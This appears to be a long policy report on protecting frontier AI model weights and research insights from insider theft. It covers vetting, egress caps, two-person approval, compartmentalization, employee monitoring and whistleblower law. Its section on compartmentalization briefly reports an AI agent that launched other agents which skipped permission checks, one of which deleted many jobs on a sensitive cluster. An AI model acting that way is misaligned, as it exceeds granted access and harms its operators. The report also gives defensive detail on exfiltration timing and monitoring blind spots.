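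Supporters of a ban have no data on whether foreign staff steal more often than Americans, so they have to rely on reasoning about coercion. That reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't provide a figure to compare with the loss of researchers.

### The argument for vetting individuals

Just Security proposes that AI companies adapt the technology control plans that defense contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see which controlled technology and under what conditions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Under Just Security's proposal, jobs with more sensitive access would require stricter screening, and an individual's contacts and conduct would usually decide the outcome.

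The proposal calls for AI companies to make one change to the usual plan by logging what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. An internal model can produce controlled information that no file contained before, for example when a researcher tests whether it can help design a weapon. Logging who opens controlled files, as an aircraft manufacturer can do with its drawings, would miss this information. Logs of prompts and outputs would help a company investigate a leak, but they would also be a valuable target because they would collect the most dangerous answers in one place.

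Nationality would still matter in some cases. Export rules have exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but these don't cover Chinese citizens. If a Chinese employee's job involved controlled technology, the company would have to apply for a license for that person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waited. Under the military rules, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese nationals out of tests meant to produce weapons-related answers, while letting them use the models for other work.

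Individual vetting fits the risk better than a general ban because it restricts people according to what they could take or learn. It is also easier to defend under discrimination law if the company asks everyone in a sensitive job the same questions. But its supporters have no more data than supporters of a ban. Screening may miss a well-prepared spy who conceals foreign contacts and reject an honest employee who reports regular calls home. If companies treated every tie to China as disqualifying, individual vetting would have the same effect as a nationality ban and require more paperwork.

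The number of people with access may matter more than which of these policies a company chooses. Suppose 1,000 employees can reach a secret, and 200 of them are citizens of countries that worry the government. Assume, without evidence, that each of the 200 is three times as likely to steal it as each of the other 800. Excluding all 200 would reduce the expected number of thefts by 43%. Limiting access to 300 people with the same mix of nationalities would reduce it by 70%. That would take access away from 700 people instead of 200, so it makes sense only if most of the 700 can do their jobs without access.

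## Limiting what one person can reach and remove

Companies use vetting and nationality rules to identify people who might steal. They can also set up their systems so that no employee can take much alone. These limits on access apply equally to all staff, whatever their nationality or location, and they still help when vetting has missed someone. They protect model weights much better than research ideas.

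### Fewer copies and fewer people

An insider who wants to steal a model's weights needs only one poorly guarded copy. RAND's 2024 study distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, services offered to the public and installations on customers' premises. Even its second security level requires companies to keep weights on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this removes entire classes of attack on staff devices. For example, a border officer who searches an engineer's laptop, or a burglar who steals it, won't find the weights on it.

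A company with many customers needs a copy of the model's weights in every data center that runs the model, along with backups. Training also produces checkpoints, which are snapshots that engineers save so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, yet companies often guard spare copies less carefully than the main one. A company that protects the final weights should also delete old checkpoints or guard them just as well.

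The official list of people who could copy the weights is often incomplete. An engineer who runs the storage servers, or the system that grants permissions, may be able to give themselves access. At ISL3, administrators receive extra rights only for a specific task and a short time. This gives a thief who takes over an administrator's account less time to use those rights, but an administrator with a genuine task can still misuse them.

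### Interfaces that don't expose the weights

Most staff need to use a model or experiment on it but do not need a copy of its weights. A narrow interface lets them send a prompt or a job to a server and receive the result. The server accepts only certain kinds of request, none of which returns the weights.

The April 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows the benefit of keeping a model's weights out of reach of people who can use the model. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, reports that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks but that nobody accessed any weights. Anthropic could end the intruders' access by closing the route they had used, which would not have worked if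 they had copied the weights.

An insider can still learn from a model's answers. In distillation, someone trains another model on those answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. According to the same blog post, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in a high-risk area such as coding or cyberattacks. Researchers have also recovered one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That is far less than a whole model, but it shows that answers can reveal something about the weights.

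Research on a model's internal workings creates a different problem, because the legitimate results can be huge. Recording 10,000 two-byte internal values for each of a million tokens produces 20 gigabytes of data. An interface that allows such downloads gives a thief a plausible excuse for moving large files. It is safer for the researcher to run the analysis where the model is hosted and download only a graph or a short table.

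### Approval by two people

Some jobs require direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handles requests for this access. The employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

The benefit of requiring a second person's approval depends on how reliable the authorized people are. In Nevo's invented example of 50 people, each 98% likely to be trustworthy, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 64%. The chance that at least two are dishonest, so that one could approve the other's request, is about 26%. If each person is 99.9% likely to be trustworthy, these chances fall to 4.9% and 0.12%. Requiring a second person reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.4 in the less reliable group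 and about 40 in the more reliable one.

These figures assume that people turn dishonest independently, but one insider may recruit another, as happened in many of the thefts that Moore and colleagues studied. Having the system choose the approver makes collusion harder, because a thief can't ask a friend to approve the request. But the approver must understand the work, or the company will repeat Microsoft's mistake with its digital escorts. The approver also sees only the stated reason, and may never know what the employee does during the session.

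Cryptography can enforce the rule more firmly than office procedure. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting the most sensitive encryption keys among several people or machines, so that a minimum number must act together. A simple version uses a straight line:

1. The company treats the key as a number and picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number.
2. It gives each of five custodians a different point on the line.
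3. Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read off the key.
4. One custodian alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

More advanced versions let the custodians use the key jointly without assembling it in one place. Dispersed staff are an advantage here because if the custodians live in different countries, no single government can force enough of them to unlock the file. But the method protects only the key, so a custodian who can reach an unlocked copy doesn't need anyone else's share.

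Anthropic doesn't claim that its approval system stops every authorized employee. Its 2025 standard, ASL-3, covers "basic" insiders, whom the company defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has that access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope, and this includes the employees who use the approval system. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and no frontier developer could yet protect against both them and the most capable state hackers.

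### Caps on outgoing data

The size of a weights file helps defenders because a large file takes longer to transfer. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte (10^12 bytes). If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, transferring the file out takes 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

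| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 MB a second | Time at 100 kB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The same weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 transcripts of 12 kB each | 120 MB | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| A one-page research note | 3 kB | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.03 seconds |

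A cap on the outbound data rate low enough to delay copying the model weights out by months would delay a page describing a research insight by only a fraction of a second. Lowering the cap further wouldn't help, because blocking three-kilobyte messages would mean blocking email.

A cap also has to apply to the combined traffic leaving a secure area. If ten servers are each allowed 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who uses all ten can move a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. The delay a cap creates is useful only if somebody notices the transfer in time. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first upload, which is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model five times at 100 kilobytes a second.

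The cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' traffic. Suppose a data center sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. The cap must then be at least four megabytes a second, enough to carry out the whole model in less than three days. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic would need about 289 days. Companies can set much lower limits in research and storage areas, where less data needs to leave. They also have to search people who enter data centers, because a one-terabyte memory card is smaller than a postage stamp and can carry data out without using the network.

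In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" caps on data leaving its systems, as one of more than 100 security controls. It didn't publish the limits, but expected to lower them over time until a thief who had already broken in would struggle to remove the model weights before staff noticed. Introducing the caps also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

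The caps were still in use in August 2026, when Anthropic listed them and two-person approval among ten notable protections for its model weights. The company blacked out caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft at the current limit would take hours or months.

Complete isolation would go further than a cap. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so a thief has to carry the data out or find a hidden channel. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals. By October, it had built prototypes to find out how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security these networks would need.

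### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in its memory to run the model, and someone who controls the computer could copy them then. Confidential computing protects the weights at this stage by using special processors that encrypt the memory the model uses and prevent other software, including the operating system, from reading it.

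The company also needs to know which software will have access to the weights. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. A separate system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint is on an approved list. If an administrator adds a few lines of code to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the system withholds the decryption key.

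This moves much of the trust from the people who run the servers to the people who write and approve the software. If an approved program can export the weights, the processor will protect that program while it does so. The company therefore also needs two people to approve changes to the list of approved programs.

Confidential computing is also weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD confidential-computing systems. A data-center technician might be able to carry out this attack, but a remote engineer can't.

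### How insights leak

An insider who wants an idea can avoid nearly all of these controls by remembering it. In a study of insight security published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how such ideas might leak. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Participants used worksheets to judge whether each grade of attacker could carry out each attack and whether particular defenses would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

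The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no judgments and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. They then subtracted one set of scores from the other to find levels where the defenses looked too weak or too strong for the attackers, and adjusted the levels. A high feasibility score means that many experts thought an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often anyone tries it.

The panel also knew more about security than about AI research. Three participants specialized in attacks through people, but only one listed expertise in AI research. Readers can't check the individual scores, because the appendix that should contain them describes compartmentalization instead.

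Of the study's 44 attack vectors, 38 come from RAND's earlier catalog for weights. The six additions are:

- information from former employees
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation toward a secret
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

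Five of the six depend on someone talking, watching or listening, which is enough to steal a short idea but not a weights file.

The experts rated human channels as highly feasible even for OC1, the weakest grade of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that attacks feasible for every grade succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. AI researchers like to discuss their work and meet competitors at conferences, and they may not know which details are secret. A former employee may not realize that a familiar technique belongs to their old employer.

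An amateur can get useful information by asking a good question over drinks, so a company can't assume that only foreign intelligence services will exploit its staff's conversations. Some human methods do take money and patience, such as training a planted candidate for a sensitive job or keeping up a long romantic deception. Some forms of listening also need unusual equipment. In 2014, MIT researchers recovered speech from high-speed video of a bag of chips as the sound made it vibrate.

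### What each insight level requires

The five insight levels are cumulative. The table shows what each one adds and how it affects daily work.

| Level | Main additions | Working from home | Travel | Internal discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements covering insights; attack detection on laptops and servers | No special limit | No special limit | No special limit |
| ISL2 | Encrypted, centrally managed devices; security training; exit procedures | No special limit | No special limit | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
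| ISL3 | Formal compartments; company devices only; no removable drives | Possible under these rules | No special limit | Sensitive details stay inside a compartment |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people for the most sensitive insights; personal devices kept out of secure areas | Only from approved, fixed office locations | Restrictions and advance approval | Extremely sensitive topics only in soundproofed rooms |
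| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; cleared staff; nobody in two of the top compartments | Forbidden | Possible bans for some roles or destinations | Only in approved secure areas |

Open discussion is restricted before home working or travel. Managers should already limit it at ISL2, and formal lists replace their judgment at ISL3. Home working and free travel are allowed until ISL4. A company could therefore let everyone work from home but stop some researchers from telling their colleagues what they are doing.

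ISL5 would also exclude many foreign staff. It limits the protected insights to people within "a single national clearance regime" (for example, cleared US persons) or an equivalent process, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A British company could presumably choose the British system, which is more open to long-term residents, but an American company that relied on US clearances would have to exclude every researcher who wasn't a citizen.

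Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional data researcher, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. At ISL1 she can read the recipe directly. At ISL2 her manager asks the other team, whose leader sends a summary. At ISL3 an authorized researcher writes a version that omits the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The first such transfer triggers an alert.

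At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, and each copy carries a hidden mark identifying its recipient. At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, and two people deliver the answer on a portable drive. From ISL2 upward, she gets what she needs without seeing the recipe, provided the person writing the summary knows which details would reveal it.

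AI agents running on a staff account widen what that account can reach. At Anthropic, an employee's unmonitored agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster.

Compartmentalization mainly reduces how much a company loses to a dishonest employee. Suppose 1,000 people, each 99.9% likely to be trustworthy, all know a company's 50 best ideas. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them is dishonest, and that person could take all 50. If the company instead gives each idea to a separate group of 20, the chance that someone is dishonest is still 63%, but each dishonest person can take only one idea. The chance that any particular idea is exposed falls to about 2%.

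This calculation assumes that the ideas are separate and that nobody needs more than one. That is rarely true in research, because progress often comes from combining ideas, and some people, such as research directors, need to see several at once. A very compact idea also can't be divided, so everyone who uses it knows all of it.

### One team at ISL3 and ISL4

Suppose 12 researchers are developing a cheaper way to train models. Five of them, including the team leader, work in the San Francisco office and three in London. The other four work from home in Denver, Toronto, Berlin and Bengaluru. Their method has two halves, a training recipe and a technique for choosing data. All 12 share a chat channel, a code repository and a weekly video call.

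To reach ISL3, the company puts the two halves in separate compartments with code names that reveal nothing about the work. The San Francisco group works on the recipe, and everyone else works on the data technique. Only the team leader belongs to both. Each group has its own repository and chat channel. The weekly call becomes two calls, followed by a short joint meeting about schedules and results that both groups may see.

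The researchers who work from home don't have to relocate. They use company laptops that block removable drives and restrict screenshots, lock papers away, and keep their screens out of sight of the windows. The company should also require them to have a room with a door, a requirement that isn't on RAND's list for this level.

The groups can still test their work together. A server combines the recipe and the data technique for a single training run, then deletes the combined version. Both groups see how well the model performed without seeing each other's code. Some failures are harder to diagnose as a result, because the cause may be in code that a researcher can't inspect.

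The number of people who know the whole method falls from 12 to one, the leader, who could still take all of it. A researcher working from home could also photograph a screen with a personal phone.

At ISL4, the four researchers who work from home lose access. The company could approve small offices in their cities, but it would have to equip each one with soundproofing, controlled entry, and exit searches, all for one person. Suppose the Berlin researcher agrees to move to London, and the Denver researcher to San Francisco. The Denver researcher stays in the data group and works in a separate secure room, because joining the recipe group would mean one more person knows both halves. The researchers in Toronto and Bengaluru can't move, so they switch to projects that involve no protected insights.

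Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that no single insider at ISL4 should be able to reach a complete set of insights, so the leader has to give up one compartment. The leader keeps the recipe and follows the data work through approved summaries. This prevents the leader from learning anything new about the data technique, but they will still remember what they already know.

The ten remaining researchers leave their phones outside the secure rooms, use wired connections and submit to searches on their way out. A London researcher needs approval to visit the San Francisco group and may need it to visit family in India. On either trip, the researcher cannot access the protected work from a hotel or a relative's home.

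The exit searches could find a drive or a printout, but one of the five people who know the recipe could still explain it to a competitor in conversation. Unless that person was the leader, the competitor would have to develop the data technique itself.

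## Monitoring staff and handling reports

Some people need to read the training recipe or work on the weights, however tightly a company limits access. Monitoring means recording what they do with that access and looking for signs of theft, though most of the people it flags will be innocent.

### From records to an investigation

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon security program, has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents and publishes a manual based on them, *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). The manual lists 40 kinds of record that a monitoring program can use. Of these, 25 are technical, such as logins, opened files, email, printing and remote connections. The other 15 include badge swipes, travel reports, company credit cards and disciplinary files. The manual advises companies to start with the records that relate to their most valuable secrets.

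Network logs don't show a file being copied from a laptop to a memory stick, so the company must also record activity on the laptop itself. Neither record shows an engineer filming the screen with a personal phone.

A typical program works in five steps:

1. A central system gathers the records and links all the accounts that belong to one person.
2. Software learns what is normal for that person and for people in similar jobs.
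3. A rule or a statistical model raises an alert when something departs from normal, such as an unusually large download.
4. An analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project.
5. If there isn't one, a small group from security, legal and human resources decides whether to preserve evidence, restrict access or interview the person.

Combining records can reveal misconduct that is hard to see in any single record. Gardner and colleagues describe an employee who disabled antivirus software, installed malware, broke into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a server. Her employer considered each event too minor to investigate. Comparing badge swipes with network connections might also have exposed the misleading entry records in Linwei Ding's case.

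### What counts as normal

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a login-monitoring system that Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues worked on at the bank Wells Fargo. By default it compares each login with the person's previous 14 days, and it gives higher scores to unfamiliar devices, network addresses and hours.

When a researcher flies from London to San Francisco, their network address and apparent working hours change at once. Monitoring software counts these as two anomalies, although the trip explains both. After two weeks, the software's baseline has adjusted to California, so the flight home can trigger alerts again. Flexible hours can instead cause the software to miss a real threat, because a theft at 3 a.m. looks normal for someone who regularly works at any time of day or night.

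A company can reduce these errors by using local time, comparing people with others in the same job, and giving the system approved travel dates, but each allowance also helps a thief. For example, the Wells Fargo design holds back "first time" warnings for new employees until they have some history, because otherwise everything they did would look new. A planted hire would benefit from the same grace period.

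A thief's habits can also become part of the baseline. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst who went to the office every Sunday and downloaded the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants. Over two years he took more than two million. His employer noticed the unusual hours and thought he was hardworking. By the second year, monitoring software would have counted Sunday downloads as normal for him. Alerts based on what someone copies, and whether the job requires it, make more sense than alerts based on when or where they log in, especially for dispersed staff.

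### Forty false alarms for four thieves

Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, four of whom are thieves. Its monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 3.6 thieves and 40 innocent people. Only about 8% of the people it flags are thieves, although a vendor could truthfully call the system 99% accurate.

This assumes that the system assesses each person once a year. If it assessed everyone every working day with the same 1% error rate, it would produce 40 false alarms a day, or about 10,000 a year. At four hours per review, the company would need more than 20 full-time analysts to handle them. To get back to 40 false alarms a year, it would have to cut the daily error rate to 0.004%.

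Requiring two warning signs helps if they are independent. A second test with the same error rates would leave about three thieves and, on average, fewer than one innocent person flagged. But warning signs often share a cause, as they do for the traveling researcher, so the real improvement would be smaller.

An alert should therefore lead to a discreet review, not an accusation. Collecting more data may not help. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) warns that excessive monitoring can produce so many alerts that analysts miss the important ones.

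### How well detectors perform

Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their system on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including a period when a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) had used staff accounts. Over 16 days the system raised about ten alerts a day, and fewer than 5% were correct. Counting each account the red team used on a given day as one case, the system caught seven of 60. A simpler model that only counted events such as logins and failed attempts caught 11 when limited to ten alerts a day.

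A real deployment would probably do worse, because the researchers kept every account the testers had used but only a tenth of the others. The testers were also outsiders using other people's accounts, and a disloyal employee who logs in as usual from their own desk should be even harder to detect from login records.

Most other studies use simulated data, because companies rarely release their logs. The most popular data set also comes from CERT. *DMFI* (2025) reports a detection rate of about 93% and a false-positive rate of about 1% on this data set, close to the rates in the 4,000-person example. Yet about 95% of its alerts were correct, compared with 8% in the example.

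The difference arises largely because the simulated company has far more culprits. One version of the CERT data has 70 malicious users out of 1,000, according to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026). If the hypothetical detector monitored that company, it would flag 63 culprits and about nine innocent people, so 87% of its alerts would be correct. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) identifies unrealistic proportions like these as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

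The behavior in the CERT data may also be too easy to classify. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a new data set by having AI agents play the staff of 20-person companies. They measured four detectors by F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct (1 is perfect). The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the CERT data but 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. When trained on the CERT data and tested on the new data, three of the four flagged everything. Five experts rated the realism of the CERT records at 1.8 out of 5 and the new ones at 4.2. The new records are also simulated, so the lower scores don't show how the detectors would perform in a real company.

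*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) shows that reducing false alarms can make a system miss malicious insiders. Its system combined several kinds of evidence and reduced false alarms on CERT data from about 80 a day to six. A much stricter version produced fewer than one every two days but caught almost no insiders. The paper calls the CERT data real although it is synthetic, which makes these results sound more practical than they are.

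Language models can both read messages and count events. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) gave ten models 51 days of records from a simulated company. All ten identified both the disgruntled insider and the malicious one. But on records from before any wrongdoing, they flagged between 2% and 81% of 48 innocent employees, depending on the model. Even a 2% rate would mean flagging about 80 innocent people in a company of 4,000.

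Eight of the ten models also accused Chris, a colleague whom the malicious insider had tricked over the phone. The insider had then logged in to Chris's account. The two models that cleared Chris detected that his usual devices were in normal use that day, while the suspicious login came from an unfamiliar computer at a home address. The other eight had the same records but treated the login as evidence against him.

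### Using AI to find leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press. Security staff give it a news article, and it searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It then suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays this account from The Information, which based it on one unnamed person. It is unclear whether the tool has identified anyone. OpenAI has been more open about using its models to investigate the recorder in its conference room.

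A list of people who could open a file is a starting point for an investigation, but it is weak evidence against any one person on it. If 300 people could read a document, at least 299 of them may be innocent, and the leaker may be someone who only heard about it in conversation.

A leak-tracing tool that can search everyone's messages would also be very useful to an intruder. According to Fortune (2024), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology, and the company told staff about the breach in April 2023. An intruder who took over the tool could use it to find the most valuable secrets instead of reading through old conversations.

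AI agents may still be useful for the tedious parts of insider-threat detection. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could help because they can review large amounts of material without getting tired, but that the agents themselves must be secure. Nobody has yet shown that agents would reduce false accusations in a real company.

### When someone leaves

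The time when an employee leaves is a better time to look for theft than an ordinary week. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 employees leave in a year, and two of the four thieves are among them. If the company applied the same detector only to those 400, it would flag about two thieves and four innocent people, so nearly a third of its alerts would be correct. It would miss the two thieves who stayed, so departure reviews can't replace other monitoring.

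Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity before and after a departure, or 90 if the records exist. Human resources should tell the monitoring team as soon as someone resigns. For staff with access to the most valuable secrets, searching all available logs would be safer, as Ding's case shows.

The company also has to end the person's access everywhere. Gardner and colleagues' checklist includes closing every account and remote session, changing shared passwords, and collecting laptops, badges and security keys. One company forgot to close an administrator account belonging to its former technology director, who used it about a month later to delete around 1,000 files. With remote staff, the company should close the accounts at the agreed time rather than wait for the laptop to arrive by courier.

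In a final interview, the company should remind the departing employee which information remains confidential. It should also tell colleagues that the employee has left, because members of a dispersed team may not notice the absence and might keep discussing unpublished work with them in a private chat.

### Legal limits on monitoring

US law mostly requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, while British and EU law also requires employers to justify it. The rules usually depend on where a person works, so an American company can't simply apply its California policy to an engineer in Berlin. Gelman and colleagues review the US state laws, which differ a great deal.

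| Place | What the employer generally has to do | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Little, if it monitors its own systems with staff consent | Secretly intercepting other people's conversations is a crime |
| California | Tell staff what personal data it collects and why | Everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording |
| New York | Give advance notice of electronic monitoring | Employers can't demand access to personal accounts |
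| Maine (2026 law) | Disclose monitoring to staff and job applicants | The law restricts surveillance in employees' homes |
| UK | Show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and assess high-risk monitoring beforehand | Covert monitoring is for exceptional cases, such as suspected crime |
| Germany | Get the agreement of the works council, if there is one | Courts may reject evidence from keystroke logging without a concrete suspicion |
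| France | Inform staff and consult their elected committee | Monitoring must be proportionate to its purpose |

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. In Germany it has a say over any technology that can monitor behavior or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the council and the employer can't agree. A company may therefore have to introduce a monitoring tool later in Munich than in San Francisco, or use a narrower version. A council might accept theft detection on condition that managers never use the logs to rate productivity. That condition would reduce security only slightly, and it might make staff more willing to cooperate.

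Employers may need to tell staff how extensive monitoring will be, as well as that it exists. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind Britain, found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be.

Monitoring records can leak. Gelman and colleagues describe how managers at the clothing company H&M in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which accidentally became visible on a shared drive. A German regulator fined the company €35.3 million. A foreign recruiter who obtained similar files from an AI company would learn which researchers were in debt, ill or angry with their manager. AI companies therefore have a security reason, as well as a legal one, to collect less of this information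 and delete it sooner.

### Whether monitoring provokes rule-breaking

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The survey alone can't show that monitoring caused this behavior, because employers may monitor people who already break rules. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they gave 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them beforehand that they would be under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more often than the others.

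Thiel and colleagues explain that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. But in an interview with Brink News, Thiel defined workplace deviance as anything from sabotage and theft to arriving late, so the results provide little evidence about whether monitoring would lead an engineer to steal model weights.

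Other research suggests that monitoring increases misconduct only slightly, or even reduces it. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of only about 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful conduct at work, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and found that theft fell. The software looked for specific suspicious transactions, so it is more like an alert on copied files than constant observation of a person's screen.

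Gardner and colleagues suggest balancing monitoring with support, such as fair treatment and help in difficult times. Their evidence includes a project in which three CERT researchers used press reports and books to rate how insiders had felt about their employers. Feeling poorly supported seemed to matter most. But the raters already knew each person had done harm, which could have influenced their ratings. Supportive management is still worthwhile, but a company shouldn't rely on it to stop a recruited spy.

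### Separating lawful disclosure from theft

A monitoring system can detect that someone is copying internal documents, but not whether the documents are for a competitor or a regulator. Companies have sometimes treated criticism as a breach. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to accept a lifelong ban on disparaging the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention that the ban existed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

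California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Employees in other roles who notice the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected lawbreaking.

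| What an employee in California does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher warns the attorney general about a catastrophic danger | SB 53 protects the report if there is reasonable cause for it |
| An employee gives a lawyer secret documents in confidence, solely to report a suspected crime | Federal trade-secret law gives immunity for the disclosure |
| An employee gives a journalist an internal safety memo | SB 53 doesn't cover this; other protections are narrow |
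| An employee sends a training recipe to a competitor or publishes model weights | No whistleblower protection is likely |

British and EU law can also protect disclosures to the press, under strict conditions. A company with offices in London and San Francisco therefore can't judge every leak by the same rule.

Large developers must also give the staff covered by SB 53 an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Ordinary monitoring could easily undo that anonymity, because security staff might see who wrote a report if the company records screens or keystrokes. Monitoring tools should have no access to the reporting system, and staff should be able to use it from a personal device. Alerts that involve a lawyer or a regulator should go to a legal team that is independent of the manager concerned.

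A company should also record when and why each investigation began. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. An alert about a huge download a week before the report would help the company's case. If the company started searching the employee's files only after the report, a court might well find that it retaliated.

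It can still be hard to tell whether a company dismissed someone for leaking or for raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and that he had earlier warned board members that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI denied that his warning led to the dismissal. The fairest test in such a dispute is how the company has treated people who shared similar documents but had never complained.

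Staff may also make a problem public if the company ignores their internal report. Gardner and colleagues describe an administrator at a messaging company who told managers about a security flaw that they did not fix. Six months after leaving, he told 5,600 customers about the flaw, using an account that the company had failed to close. The manual presents him as a malicious insider, but the details match the case of Bret McDanel, whose conviction an appeals court overturned in 2003 after prosecutors conceded it was a mistake.

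## What companies promise and governments require

An AI company can adopt access limits, vetting and monitoring without telling anyone. Outsiders can hold it only to its public promises and legal requirements, and neither covers insider risk very thoroughly.

### Five companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's public account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what protections it will add if it finds them. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023, five of them in 2026. The table lists the edition used for each company, and later revisions may differ from the 2025 editions.

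| Company and edition | Promise about theft | Position on insiders | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | ASL-3 excludes staff who can get access to systems that process weights | Chief executive and a designated officer; yearly outside review of procedure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability | Restricted access and monitoring; doesn't specify which insiders it should withstand | Internal advisory group, board committee and outside security auditors |
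| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND security levels matched to a model's abilities | Depends on the level; RAND leaves insiders out below SL3 | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Protection against hacking and theft for high-risk models | Only a core research team, or a small number of experts, gets access | Senior managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | Doesn't specify whether employees count | The company's own reviews; staff can report breaches anonymously |

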